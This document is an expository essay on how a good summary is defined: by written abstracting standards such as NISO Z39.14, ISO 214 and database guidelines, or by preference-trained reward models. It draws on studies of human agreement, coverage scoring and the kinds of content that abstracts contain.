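# Written professional standards and learned preferences as ways to define a good summary

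## Why "write a good summary" does not define a task

The instruction "summarize this well" leaves out most of what a writer would need to know. People who write summaries for a living, such as the abstractors who prepare entries for scientific databases, usually get the rest from written rules about what to include and how long the summary should be. Developers of language models have often supplied it by showing people pairs of summaries, asking which one is better, and training a model to write the kind that people pick.

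Binggeli (1997), in *INIS*, a manual for people who write abstracts for the International Atomic Energy Agency's database of nuclear literature, imagines a paper titled "The Preservation of Food and Nutritional Value: Conventional Methods and Irradiation" and describes three different abstracts of it. (An abstract is a brief, objective representation of a document that a reader can follow without the document.) One, in a trade journal, would compare the economics of irradiating food with those of refrigerating or heating it, including how well each method works, how much long-term investment it needs, and how consumers respond to it. Another, for biochemists, would stress the biochemical and nutritional changes in irradiated food and give some comparable data for the conventional methods. The third would deal with public health, and with whether the experimental data and the legislation are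 adequate to rule out risks to the population.

Binggeli calls all three abstracts "slanted", a neutral term here meaning that each covers only part of the document. Binggeli considers slanting justified when a document is long and of general interest and only parts of it concern a particular reader. All three abstracts can be accurate, and there is no reason to rank one above the others until somebody names the reader. Writing a good abstract of this paper is therefore an underspecified task, meaning that many outputs satisfy the instruction and the instruction doesn't determine which is best.

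Software researchers have a nearly identical notion for the prompts that developers write for language models. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification as leaving essential requirements out of a prompt, so that "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible." To test how models handle unstated requirements, the researchers drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, advising travelers, describing products), wrote prompts that stated ten of them, and checked the outputs against all 20. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The models did well on general format requirements, such as opening with a high-level summary, and badly on requirements that apply only in some circumstances, such as warning about the weather at a destination.

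The guesses also changed between model versions. OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce skimmable outputs when the prompt did not ask for them. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and the stronger ones guessed more often, so current models probably guess more often still. But even a correct guess depends on how the developer happened to train that version.

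### How far people disagree about what matters

If readers agreed on what matters most in a text, a summary for no particular reader could cover that by default.

Rath, Resnick and Savage (1961), in *The formation of abstracts by the selection of sentences*, ran an early test of whether people select the same sentences for an abstract. Passonneau and Nenkova (2003), in *Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries*, recount that six people each chose 20 sentences from each of ten *Scientific American* articles. On average, all six agreed on 1.6 of the 20, or 8%. Unanimity among six people is a strict standard, and it counts choosing different sentences with the same content as a disagreement. But the judges also matched their own earlier choices only 55% of the time.

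Rath and colleagues found that people's sentence selections varied less than chance would predict, but considerably more than those of the automatic methods of the day, which looked for frequent words. The automatic methods agreed closely with one another and very little with the people. A fixed procedure easily produces consistent selections, so its consistency is not evidence that it has found what readers care about.

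The experiment in *Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019) is more useful here because it varied how much the instruction specified. Five crowdworkers summarized each of 100 news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* and highlighted the sentences they had relied on. In one condition, the workers covered whatever they considered most important. In the other, their summaries of the same articles had to answer three questions that other workers had written about each article. The articles averaged 16.59 sentences. The table gives the average number of sentences per article that reached each level of agreement.

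| Workers who chose the sentence | No questions | Three questions |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.028 | 0.251 |
| At least four | 0.213 | 0.712 |
| At least three | 0.627 | 1.392 |
| At least two | 1.695 | 2.404 |
| At least one | 5.413 | 4.524 |

Across the 100 articles, all five workers chose the same sentence about three times without questions and about 25 times with them. The table also shows that, among sentences chosen by at least one worker, the share chosen by a majority was about 12% without the questions and 31% with them.

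One of the articles was about the illuminated letters from Yankee Stadium, which had failed to sell at Sotheby's. The questions were about when the auction took place, who owned the letters and when they had gone up. Both published summaries written with the questions name the owner, the former player Reggie Jackson, and give the date 1976. Of the two written without them, one mentions some Mets memorabilia in the same sale, and the other gives the auction estimate but doesn't name Jackson.

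Giving the workers three questions more than doubled majority agreement but left most of the disagreement in place. The workers converged on sentences that answered the questions because Kryściński and colleagues told them to answer the questions. The experiment could not test whether those were good questions to ask about the article, which somebody had decided before the workers began. Likewise, agreement among the people who apply any written standard does not prove that its content is right.

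There is some evidence that people can sometimes agree on what a summary should contain. Passonneau and Nenkova cite work by Jing and colleagues in which people agreed well about very short summaries of single documents, but less well as the summaries grew longer. People can often name the one or two central points of a text but have trouble with the next ten. Passonneau and Nenkova also describe a collection by van Halteren and Teufel of 50 summaries, each 100 words long, of one 600-word text. No consensus emerged on the ideal content. The summaries also did not fall into distinct groups, which might have happened if the writers had had a few different audiences in mind.

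Even experts disagree about what a summary should include, though shared conventions seem to reduce the disagreement. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), 18 experts in four fields rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for a summary to answer each question on a list. The average correlation between raters (1 would be perfect agreement on the ranking, 0 none) was 0.60 for meeting transcripts, 0.46 for abstracts of clinical trials, 0.26 for the related-work sections of computational linguistics papers, and 0.16 for the discussion sections of astrophysics papers. The paper suggests that agreement was higher for meetings and trials because they have established conventions about what a summary contains.

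The raters' comments fit that reading. All three physicians gave the top score to naming a trial's main intervention. One reason given was that the intervention is part of PICO, a scheme (patients, intervention, comparison, outcome) that physicians learn for framing clinical questions. The five astrophysicists had no such scheme, and when asked how much it mattered to state the broader field a study contributes to, two answered 1, two answered 3 and one answered 4. The samples are small, with three to five raters per field, and people who rate questions may behave differently when they write.

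The same work covered 13 language models released up to 2024, and each was extremely consistent from run to run in what it kept and dropped. However, those choices had an average correlation of only 0.24 with the experts' ratings. Unlike Rath's judges, a model given an underspecified task produces a stable answer, but it may not be the one the reader would choose.

### Two ways to fill the gap

One remedy is to write down the missing criteria. A written specification states what an output must contain or avoid. Binggeli's manual, for example, lists five essentials, from the topic of an investigation to its conclusions. A rubric is a written specification in the form of a checklist. It breaks "good" into criteria that a grader can check separately, often with a weight on each. A rubric for summaries of clinical trials might award two points for the main result and one for the number of patients.

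The grader can be an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an output meets a criterion or which of two outputs is better. Yang and colleagues used LLM judges and simple scripts to check their requirements one at a time. On a sample they also checked by hand, the judges agreed with humans 95.6% of the time.

Writing down every criterion is hard because somebody has to think of them all, and the ones that matter only in unusual cases are easy to miss. A longer list also doesn't always help the writer. When Yang and colleagues put more requirements into a single prompt, up to 19, the models met a smaller share of them, with drops of as much as 19%.

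The alternative is to skip the criteria and collect judgments. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes how OpenAI researchers did this with Reddit posts. Labelers, people paid to judge outputs, read a post and two summaries of it and picked the better one, a judgment called a preference comparison. The researchers used many thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes in a post and a summary and returns a single number that is higher when labelers would be more likely to prefer the summary.

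The model that writes the summaries is called the policy. In each round of reinforcement learning, the policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make high-scoring summaries more likely. The known danger is overoptimization, where too much training against the score makes the summaries worse even as their scores keep rising.

Much of the method's appeal is that labelers never have to explain their choices. People can often tell which of two summaries is better without being able to state a rule. The method also lets the researchers leave some questions open. Stiennon and colleagues note that the target length is implicitly part of the summarization task, since a longer or shorter summary may be better depending on how the reader weighs conciseness against coverage. They capped summaries at 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) and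 let the labelers' choices determine the balance within that limit.

The two remedies mix in practice. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labelers detailed written instructions and told them to judge how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary. The instructions guided the labelers, but the policy received only the score. An LLM judge can also serve either method, by checking a summary against each item of a rubric or by choosing between two summaries without being given criteria.

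### Coverage, omissions and auditability

We can compare the methods by their coverage, omissions and auditability. Coverage is the share of the information that should be in a summary that the summary includes. An omission is a piece of that information that is missing. Auditability is how well an outsider can find out which criterion produced a judgment and check whether the judge applied it.

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. A reader can check a suspicious statement against the source, but every summary leaves out nearly all of its source, and almost all of those cuts are fine. To identify the ones that aren't, a judge needs some list of what the summary should have included.

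Passonneau and Nenkova showed one way to build such a list. They broke four people's summaries of the same set of news articles, about a financial crisis at Philippine Airlines, into 35 units of content. Two units, the airline's debt of about $2.1 billion and its shutdown, appeared in all four summaries. Six appeared in three summaries, 12 in two, and 15 in one. Each unit's weight is the number of people who included it. A new summary's score is the total weight of its units, divided by the highest total possible with that number of units.

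If a summary has room for four units, the highest possible score is 14, for including the debt, the shutdown and any two of the six units with weight 3. There are 15 ways to choose those two, so 15 different summaries get a perfect score. Replacing one of the two with a unit that only one person mentioned lowers the score to 12 out of 14.

This version of the score does not reliably penalize omissions. A summary that mentioned only the debt would also get a perfect score, because no other unit has a higher weight. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) defines a second score that compares the summary with an ideal one containing as many units as the average human summary. In the airline case, the human summaries averaged 15 units, and the 15 highest-weighted units have a total weight of 40, so the summary that mentions only the debt gets 4 out of 40.

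Nenkova and colleagues state that the weights depend on the assumption that the people who wrote the summaries were equally capable and good at the task. A fact then counts as more important when more writers mention it. Only one of the four writers mentioned that the shutdown left much of the Philippines without air service, so omitting it lowers a summary's score very little, even though a stranded passenger might consider it important.

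The list can also go unwritten. The labelers working for Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries, and they also rated some for coverage on a seven-point scale, meaning how much of the important information in the post the summary contained. They received no list of the important information for each post, so each labeler had to decide what was important before judging how much of it the summary included. Two labelers could both give a summary a 5 but think different facts were missing.

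A rating like that can still be a fair measure of quality, especially when averaged over many labelers, but an outsider who sees the 5 cannot tell what was missing. With the airline list, the outsider can look up the missing unit and see how many of the four writers included it, but not why they thought it belonged.

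## The American and international standards for abstracts

Two committees of specialists wrote standards for what an abstract should contain, and publishers and databases have been able to use them for about half a century. The American standard is *Guidelines for Abstracts* (1997), numbered Z39.14, which revises a 1971 text. It comes from the National Information Standards Organization (NISO), which writes standards for libraries and publishers. The international standard is *Documentation* (1976), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and is usually known as ISO 214. Both documents are short and address authors as well as professional abstractors. They are recommendations, and neither provides for anyone to check abstracts against it.

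### Who wrote them, and whether they still stand

The American work came first. In January 1969 a subcommittee took over a draft that two earlier subcommittees had begun. Its members wrote and edited papers, prepared abstracts or taught abstracting, in fields such as education, psychology, chemistry, physics and biology. They also drew on a guide by UNESCO and two physics organizations. They sent their draft to standards groups and to people known to be interested in abstracts, received more than 50 substantive comments, and revised it extensively. NISO recounts this in the standard's foreword but doesn't include the comments or the committee's answers, so readers can't learn from the standard who objected to a rule or why the committee kept it.

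The chairman of that subcommittee then headed the group that wrote ISO 214 between 1971 and 1975, largely from the American text. National standards bodies in 28 countries approved it and none opposed it. When NISO revised the American standard in the 1990s, it took changes and examples from ISO 214. The two standards agree on most points, but because each borrows from the other, their agreement is weak evidence that the rules are right.

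The revision committee had seven members, including staff of Chemical Abstracts Service and of the Getty's bibliography of art history. They made enough substantive changes that NISO had to submit the text for a second public review.

The American standard, NISO's *Guidelines for Abstracts*, is probably still in force. NISO reaffirmed the text in 2002, 2010 and 2015, according to its project record, and still publishes it under the 2015 reaffirmation. One seller of standards lists it as current. Another, Intertek Inform, lists it as superseded on June 15, 2022, but this is most likely a database error, since the replacements listed include the 1979 edition of the same standard and a 1972 standard for writing Arabic in Roman letters. ISO confirmed its 1976 text in December 2020 and began a new periodic review in October 2025.

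### What the clauses ask for

Both standards distinguish an abstract from an extract and a summary, which people often confuse with it. An extract is one or more passages taken from a document to represent the whole. Rath's judges produced extracts when they picked sentences from magazine articles. A summary briefly restates the main findings and conclusions, usually at the end of a document, for a reader who has just read the rest. ISO notes that such a summary usually omits the purpose and methods, so writers should not use "abstract" and "summary" interchangeably. By these definitions, the Reddit "summaries" that Stiennon and colleagues collected were abstracts, because the labelers judged them on behalf of someone who would read nothing else.

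The two main kinds of abstract are the informative abstract, which states a document's purpose, methods, results and conclusions, and the indicative abstract, which describes its subject without reporting the findings. NISO prints both kinds for one article about root-knot nematodes, worms that damage sweet potatoes in Mississippi. The informative version names three commercial fumigants that significantly increased yields and quality. It gives the dose for each, the depth, and the number of days to wait before planting, and includes a warning that one season's test is not enough. The indicative version lists specific chemicals and notes only that the article has results for them. A farmer could act on the informative version but not on the indicative one, which the NISO committee included only to show why an informative abstract is worth writing.

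NISO recommends informative abstracts for experiments, inquiries and surveys, and indicative ones for essays, editorials and very long works. ISO puts more emphasis on information, asking for as much as the type and style of the document permit. According to a footnote, indicative abstracts cost less to prepare and may be all a publisher can afford, but economics should not be confused with standards of quality.

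The content elements, meaning the kinds of information that an abstract should contain, are nearly the same in both documents:

- **Purpose:** the objectives and scope of the study, or the reasons for writing the document.
- **Methodology:** the techniques, described only as far as the reader needs in order to understand the rest.
- **Results:** what the study found, whether by experiment or in theory.
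- **Conclusions:** what the results imply, especially for the original purpose.

A writer may include in an abstract findings that are incidental to the document but valuable to people in other fields, such as a newly measured physical constant. The writer must not exaggerate their importance.

Often the results don't all fit in the abstract. NISO then gives priority to new and verified events and to results that contradict earlier theories. ISO's list also includes findings of long-term value, significant discoveries, and findings that the author knows are relevant to a practical problem, but ISO asks only that "some of" these come first. If an abstract has room for either a measurement that contradicts a theory or a cheaper way to run a factory, NISO's rule favors the measurement, while ISO's allows either.

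ISO 214 also contains three instructions that the 1997 American standard lacks, although the American committee worked from the ISO text. Writers must keep conjecture separate from fact. They must make clear whether numbers are raw or derived, and whether they come from one observation or several. They should also indicate the limits of accuracy and reliability. A reader who has only the abstract needs this information to decide how far to trust a result.

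Both standards also forbid information or claims that are not in the document. NISO adds that an abstract should keep the balance and emphasis of the original, unless it is a slanted abstract of the kind Binggeli describes. NISO's example is three abstracts of one paper on exposing materials to flame. The version for the plastics industry reports that a heat-resistant fabric was destroyed at 427 °C. The version for the rubber industry reports that the heating measured behind layers of silicone rubber agreed with theory. The version for makers of protective clothing reports that double-layer suits protect much better than single-layer ones. No finding appears in more than one version. The rule about balance does not apply when a writer has a particular audience in mind, and the standard has no other rule for deciding what that audience needs.

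The limits on length are the most precise clauses.

| Document | American standard | International standard |
|---|---|---|
| Articles and parts of books | 250 words | Under 250 words |
| Notes and short communications | 100 words | Under 100 words |
| Editorials and letters to the editor | 30 words | Often a single sentence |
| Theses and other long works | 300 words, on a single page | Under 500 words, preferably on a single page |

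NISO calls these lengths maximums but offers them only for when nobody has specified a length. ISO cautions that a document's content often matters more than its length in deciding how long the abstract should be.

### Which clauses a stranger could check

The clauses differ in what a checker would need in order to apply them. The table sorts the main ones.

| What the checker needs | Clauses |
|---|---|
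| The abstract alone | Length; complete sentences; definitions of unfamiliar abbreviations; no footnotes; some statement of purpose, methods, results and conclusions |
| The abstract and the source | No added information or claims; no exaggeration of side findings; the same balance and emphasis as the source |
| Judgment about the subject and the reader | Results described "as concisely and informatively as possible"; only as much method as the reader needs; priority among results |

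The ban on added claims is the easiest of the source-based clauses to apply. A checker can look for each of the abstract's statements in the document, and two careful checkers should usually agree. Balance is harder to check because neither standard includes a way to measure it. If a third of an article's discussion is about a side effect and the abstract covers it in half a sentence, the checker has to decide whether that is too little.

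A checker can't apply the rules on priority using the source alone. To tell whether a result contradicts earlier theories, the checker has to know those theories. The rules also cover findings that the author *knows* are relevant to a practical problem, and strictly speaking only the author can confirm that knowledge.

An abstract that reports only one minor result out of ten still passes a check for "results". The standards are least helpful for deciding which results deserve the space.

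### Coding the tungsten carbide abstract

One of the model informative abstracts printed in both standards shows how the content elements apply to a real text. It summarizes a two-page 1971 chemistry article, "Tungsten carbide as anode material for fuel cells". A fuel cell produces electricity by oxidizing a fuel at an electrode called the anode, which is often made of platinum, an expensive metal. The abstract is about 70 words long and consists of two full sentences followed by the single word "Graph".

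According to the first sentence, the researchers compared equal-sized electrodes of tungsten carbide and a form of platinum by measuring current at different voltages while the electrodes oxidized formaldehyde in sulfuric acid at 70 °C. Tungsten carbide did better at the voltages that matter for fuel cells. The second sentence gives the current per gram of tungsten carbide after three hours: 650 milliamps with formaldehyde as the fuel, 500 with hydrogen and 160 with formic acid.

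| Element | First sentence | Second sentence | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Only a hint, in the mention of fuel cell anodes | Nothing | Implied |
| Methodology | Type of measurement, electrodes, fuel, acid, temperature | Duration and two more fuels | Explicit |
| Results | Tungsten carbide better than platinum | Three currents | Explicit |
| Conclusions | Nothing | Nothing | Missing |

"Graph" belongs to none of the four elements. It is an optional detail about the document, which NISO allows at the end.

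The two standards differ on whether the missing statement of purpose is a fault. ISO lets writers omit the purpose if the title or the rest of the abstract makes it clear, and here the title does. NISO tells writers to state the purpose in the abstract and to avoid repeating the title, with no such exception. On a literal reading, the model abstract in the American standard breaks that standard's own rule, though the examples are in an appendix that is not formally part of the standard.

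A generous coder could count "superior in the potential range of interest" as a conclusion, since it connects the measurements to fuel cells. I would call it a result. Because coders could disagree, the report needs a fixed rule that a conclusion must go beyond the researchers' comparison, for example by recommending that engineers replace platinum with tungsten carbide.

The abstract also falls short of ISO's demands on accuracy, because it gives no margins of error and doesn't make clear whether the currents come from one run or several. Another model abstract, about lead under high pressure, includes a margin of error, reporting a change of crystal structure at 130 kilobars, plus or minus 10. The tungsten carbide abstract gives no figures for platinum, so a reader learns that tungsten carbide was better but not by how much. The article may describe voltages at which platinum did better,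 but a reader couldn't tell from the abstract.

### How well published abstracts fit

Salager-Meyer (1991), in *Medical English abstracts*, divided 77 abstracts published between 1987 and 1989 into "moves", passages that each do one job, such as stating the purpose or reporting results. Salager-Meyer judged 48% of the abstracts "poorly structured", meaning that they had some deficiency in how they presented the study. A 1990 paper by Salager-Meyer is sometimes cited for finding that 52% of abstracts were well structured. Montesi and Gil Urdiciain (2005), in *Recent Linguistic Research into Author Abstracts*, list the same 77 abstracts for both papers, so the two figures are one finding and not a replication.

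Medical research is close to the kind of work the standards were written for, so a poor fit between field and standard cannot easily explain that result. Tibbo's *Abstracting across the disciplines* (1992) applied content analysis to abstracts from the natural sciences, the social sciences and the humanities, and considered the implications for abstracting standards. NISO's committee put it on the 1997 standard's reading list, along with both of Salager-Meyer's papers.

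A later study built its coding scheme from ISO 214 and from Tibbo's categories. Jamar, Šauperl and Bawden (2014), in *The components of abstracts*, coded 400 abstracts from 2003 to 2009, 100 from each of two journals in materials science and two in library and information science. The table gives the percentage of abstracts in which they found each element. (They also looked for hypotheses and found almost none.)

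| Element | *Materials and Technology* | *Materials Science and Technology* | *Journal of Librarianship and Information Science* | *Journal of Documentation* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 86 | 92 | 96 | 42 |
| Purpose | 11 | 6 | 13 | 96 |
| Methods | 79 | 74 | 73 | 99 |
| Results | 69 | 83 | 69 | 98 |
| Conclusions | 28 | 17 | 51 | 83 |

The *Journal of Documentation* was the only one of the four with structured abstracts, which have a labeled heading for each element. A purpose appeared in 96% of its abstracts, compared with 13% in the other journal in the same field. The headings probably explain much of that gap, though Jamar and colleagues point out that the journal was also the most cited of the four and may have had better submissions to choose from. ISO tells writers to cite background sparingly if at all, yet background was the most common element in the other three journals.

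The low figures partly reflect the method of counting. Jamar and colleagues gave each sentence one code. The first sentence of the tungsten carbide abstract contains both a method and a result, so one of them would go uncounted. Montesi and Gil Urdiciain report that writers in many fields combine their methods with another part of the abstract like this. Counting sentences also misses a purpose that is clear only from the title, which ISO accepts. No second person coded the abstracts, so the study doesn't measure how often two coders would agree.

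High figures can also mislead, because an abstract can contain a required element and still lack the fact that a reader most needs from that element. Jamar and colleagues cite a study by Hartley and Betts of 100 social science abstracts, of which 84% described the method but only 36% gave the number of participants.

### Bad abstracts, or a standard for experimental science

Humanities abstracts often lack an element because the article lacks it too. Montesi and Gil Urdiciain describe Hyland's study of 1,040 abstracts in eight fields. About half had a methods passage, but those of philosophy papers hardly ever did. A philosopher who argues that a concept is incoherent usually has no procedure to report. In *Components of abstracts*, Šauperl, Klasinc and Lužar (2008) tested ISO's elements on abstracts in pharmacology, sociology, and Slovenian language and literature, and found that the abstracts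 contained different information in each field. Even within pharmacology, abstracts in Slovenian journals differed from those in international ones, which the researchers attribute partly to different ideas of what a journal and an abstract are for.

The standards recommend indicative abstracts for documents that have no methods or results to report. NISO's examples in the 1997 revision include abstracts of articles on Renaissance readings of Vitruvius and on the Holy Sepulchre, and of a dissertation on the baroque guitar. A philosophy abstract without methods may therefore comply with the standard. But the standards have almost no rules about the substance of indicative abstracts. A historian's article can have a central claim, just as a chemist's has a central result, and an indicative abstract may leave that claim out.

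Omitting methods or results is harder to justify in experimental fields, where the articles nearly always have them. Even there, Montesi and Gil Urdiciain cite a study by Anderson and MacLean in which 12 of 80 medical abstracts had no conclusion but were apparently no less informative. Counting the elements in an abstract therefore doesn't show whether an omission is harmful.

Jamar and colleagues tested whether readers would grade abstracts higher if the missing elements were added. They took 12 abstracts from each journal and wrote two new versions of each. One was 182 words long and followed the most common structure in its field. The other was 250 words long and contained background, purpose, method, sample, results and conclusions. Ninety-six researchers, who did not know which version they were reading, graded abstracts from 1 to 5. In materials science, the originals averaged 3.79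 and the 250-word versions 3.75. In library and information science, the averages were 3.76 and 3.58.

The differences are small, and the original abstracts had an advantage because the articles' own authors wrote them. Jamar and colleagues suggest that looser descriptions of each element make it easier for authors to adapt an abstract to the article, but say this needs further research. They still recommend one set of elements for all the sciences, with room to adjust the content to the field.

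## The instructions abstracting services gave their writers

The American and international standards let the writer decide which results deserve the space. Services that employ abstractors to fill a database usually have their own instructions, which can be more specific because the editors know what the database is for.

Borko and Chatman (1963), in *Criteria for acceptable abstracts*, compared 130 sets of instructions that scientific publications had prepared for their abstractors, in order to find criteria for judging computer-produced abstracts. An editor can partly trust a trained colleague's judgment and ask about anything in the abstract that looks odd. With a program, the editor has only the output, so somebody has to state what makes an abstract acceptable.

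Researchers compared the instructions by function, content and form, and concluded that different subjects do not necessarily need different kinds of abstract. The significant difference was between informative abstracts, which report a document's findings, and indicative abstracts, which don't.

Borko and Chatman derived criteria for abstracts of scientific literature, but noted that they had not yet validated them. They had surveyed the people who ran the publications rather than the readers. Gibson (1992), in *Towards a Discourse Theory of Abstracts and Abstracting*, objects that a survey like this is an ethnography of the authorities and has little to do with what readers expect. A rule might appear in most of the 130 sets of instructions only because editors borrowed it from one another.

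### Eleven sets of guidelines

Wheatley and Armstrong (1997), in *A Survey of the Content and Characteristics of Electronic Abstracts*, found much less common ground. They asked 20 publishers for their guidelines and examined the guidelines for eleven databases. Some publishers had none, such as Elsevier, which used only abstracts written by authors. The guidelines they received ranged from a page or two to a 41-page manual on abstracts alone.

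Most of the databases indexed journals and similar publications:

- INSPEC, from Britain's Institution of Electrical Engineers
- LISA, on library and information science, from the publisher Bowker-Saur
- WeldaSearch, from the Welding Institute
- PsycINFO, from the American Psychological Association
- CAB, on agriculture
- Index New Zealand, from the country's national library
- three databases from the Royal Society of Chemistry

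The other two, SOSIG for the social sciences and OMNI for medicine, were free guides to useful websites, mainly for British universities. The table shows where the instructions differed most.

| Question | Some services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| How long should the abstract be? | LISA: 60 to 80 words. WeldaSearch: 50 to 100, and never over 150. | SOSIG: no limit. CAB: 100 to 250 words if informative, up to 500 if indicative. |
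| May the writer evaluate the source? | OMNI: yes, with emphasis on evaluation. | SOSIG, LISA and CAB: no. |
| May the writer copy passages? | LISA: yes, extracts can be useful. | Royal Society of Chemistry and INSPEC: advise against it. |
| Will the author's own abstract do? | INSPEC, LISA, PsycINFO and Index New Zealand: yes, in some form. | Royal Society of Chemistry: seldom. |

The editors of LISA would have been pleased if an abstractor copied two good sentences from an article, but the Royal Society of Chemistry would have considered it plagiarism.

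The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because Borko and Chatman were describing the general content of scientific abstracts, while Wheatley and Armstrong were comparing detailed rules, including rules for describing websites. Gibson noticed the same pattern in some 25 books, standards and articles on abstracting, which defined an abstract in remarkably similar ways but often contradicted each other on how to write one.

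The Welding Institute required its abstractors to name the types of welding process and steel in an article, even if the author did not make them appear significant. No other producer in the survey mentioned adding value to an abstract by bringing out information that the author had left in the background. The rule departs from NISO's advice, which is to keep the balance of the original unless the abstract is slanted. An author writing about cracks may name the steel only once, in a description of the samples, but an engineer who works with that steel would want to find the article.

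The Welding Institute's rule is also unusually easy to audit, because a checker only has to find the processes and steels in the article and look for them in the abstract. Checking an abstract against the national standards' advice about which results come first requires knowledge of the field.

### A detailed house specification

Binggeli's manual for the atomic energy database is more explicit than most of these guidelines and separates essential content from desirable content. An abstract must include the topic of the investigation and the four content elements of the national standards. An expert must also be able to tell from the title and abstract why the document belongs in a nuclear database. Incidental findings, such as side effects or an unexpected agreement with data from a related field, are desirable. Writers who include them should be as specific as possible, so that these findings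 don't compete with the main results.

The five essentials are the same for every subject, but the details that satisfy them vary. For a radiation experiment on animals, the writer should give the dose, the environmental conditions, and perhaps the strain. For a paper in theoretical physics, the writer should give the mathematical method and the conditions under which the theory applies.

Binggeli tells writers to give an established measurement with its probable margin of error and a reference to the technique behind it. In biology, the writer may need to give a range of values, the statistical significance or the number of controls. Binggeli also warns against giving more precision than the work supports. If researchers measured a melting point as 430 °C, give or take 5, an abstract that gives 431.27 °C is more precise but less accurate than their result. Binggeli's own model abstracts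 never give a margin of error, though several give ranges.

Writers must also separate conjecture from fact. In Binggeli's example, an author hopes that experiments now under way will confirm a result at very high temperatures as well as medium ones. Binggeli's replacement omits the hope and states only what has been tested: "Validity has so far been tested for the medium temperature range only."

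Some of the instructions are hard to follow together. Abstractors may not add criticism, but when they abstract a survey article they should indicate its intellectual depth, for example by calling it "brief" or written "on a popularizing level". Such a description helps a specialist decide not to read the article, but it is a judgment about it. The manual is also inconsistent about purpose, which is one of the essentials. Binggeli takes an author's abstract about experiments on cavity reactors and marks the sentence stating their principal purpose as unnecessary, because anyone in reactor technology would know why such experiments are done. A second model abstract of the same work opens with that purpose.

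Under the manual, a subject specialist resolves conflicts like these and has final responsibility for editing every abstract. Author abstracts are preferable where they exist, and otherwise a subject specialist should write one. Small changes are often necessary because the database has a wider readership than the original journal. For example, the editor might spell out an acronym that the journal's readers would recognize. The abstract may not exceed 2,000 characters, or about 300 words.

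If the service knows who wrote an abstract, it puts either the word "author" or the abstractor's initials after the text. So a reader can often find out who chose the contents, but not which instruction led to a particular choice or what the editor changed.

### Three abstracts of one article

Suppose researchers ask 40 inspectors to look for cracks in gamma-ray images of welded pipes from a nuclear power plant. They expect experienced inspectors to find more cracks, and the results confirm this. In their article, they mention in passing that the pipes are stainless steel and that the welders used an electric arc with a tungsten electrode. WeldaSearch, the atomic energy database and PsycINFO could all reasonably include this article.

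The Welding Institute's abstractor would have to name the stainless steel, the tungsten-arc process, the gamma-ray test and the pipes. The rule suits people who look for articles by material or process. In the same guidelines, the Institute also told abstractors not to be afraid of repeating words from the title, because repetition helps with computer searching.

For the atomic energy database, the abstract would have to make clear that the pipes come from a nuclear plant. Binggeli explains that experts should be able to see why the record is within the database's scope. The abstractor should also give the share of cracks that the inspectors found, with a margin of error, and say whether the researchers observed the effect of experience or inferred it.

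A PsycINFO abstractor would start with the hypothesis about experience, then give the method, the results and their implications. The guidelines also ask for the study's location and descriptions of the subjects, such as their ages. Wheatley and Armstrong count PsycINFO among the few services that anticipated how users might limit a search. For example, a psychologist looking for studies of older workers needs the inspectors' ages but has little use for the type of steel.

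An abstract that omitted the steel would be complete for PsycINFO and defective for WeldaSearch.

### Abstracts for readers and for search

People read abstracts to decide whether to get the full document, but computers also search them for words that match a query, and the Welding Institute's advice on repeating words points to this second use. *Abstracts and Abstracting in Knowledge Discovery* (Pinto and Lancaster, 1999) discusses criteria for judging abstracts and compares the requirements of human readers with those of computer searching. It concludes that abstracts remain valuable for retrieval even when the full text is available electronically.

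The two uses can call for different wording. Repeating the title in the first sentence of an abstract doesn't help someone who has just read it, and most guidelines that addressed such repetition discouraged it. But if a search covers only the abstract, a word that appears only in the title can't produce a match. The National Library of New Zealand told abstractors to use synonyms for the index terms attached to a record. If the index term was "elderly people", an abstract that mentioned "older adults" would let a searcher find the record with either phrase, though a reader might see only inconsistent wording.

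Negative statements can cause the opposite problem. A sentence saying that a study did not examine corrosion helps a reader rule the study out, but a simple search for "corrosion" will still return the abstract.

Wheatley and Armstrong found that more than half of the abstracts they examined repeated information from the title, despite the guidelines. They doubted that this helped much on the web, where search engines already covered the titles, and pointed out that it may be hard to write about a subject without using the obvious words for it.

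### What the finished abstracts covered

Armstrong and Wheatley (1998), in *Writing abstracts for online databases*, treat guidelines as evidence of what a producer intended. To see what abstracts actually contained, they had eight project workers trained in librarianship examine about 30 abstracts from each of 15 databases. The workers chose up to five main points from each source document and checked whether the abstract mentioned them.

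Overall, the abstracts contained about 36% of the points. ADAM, a guide to websites on art and design, did best, with 64%. Wheatley and Armstrong had also read the guidelines of three databases in the survey. The relative scores of these databases work out at about 51% for OMNI, 45% for LISA and 26% for SOSIG.

OMNI's abstracts contained about twice as many of the points as SOSIG's, although both averaged 58 words. The instructions may be part of the reason. OMNI asked for a description of the website and its purpose, source and audience, while SOSIG asked only for the subject, the source and any limits of place or time. But the two guides described different kinds of websites, and the sample had only about 30 abstracts from each, so other explanations are possible.

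The length limits had no obvious effect. LISA's abstracts averaged 92 words, well over the 60 to 80 that its abstractors were supposed to write, perhaps because LISA also accepted authors' abstracts. SOSIG had no limit, but its abstracts were much shorter.

Wheatley and Armstrong acknowledge that the scores could be measuring how far the workers and the abstractors agreed, so the 36% doesn't show that the abstracts omitted 64% of what they should have contained. The workers chose the main points themselves, and found the first easy to identify but the later ones harder. They also didn't choose the points according to each service's instructions, so an abstractor could follow those instructions exactly and still get a low score.

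The survey also recorded features that are easier to identify than main points.

| Feature | Sources that had it | Abstracts that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Bibliography | 35% | 8% |
| Figures | 35% | 4% |
| Tables | 16% | 2% |

In LISA, 60% of the sources had a bibliography, but none of the abstracts mentioned it. Wheatley and Armstrong call this "especially culpable" in a database for librarians. However, according to the instructions they report, LISA told its abstractors only to reflect the content or keep the flavor of the original, so nobody seems to have written down the expectation they were failing to meet. The researchers had no time to ask users whether they wanted to know about bibliographies.

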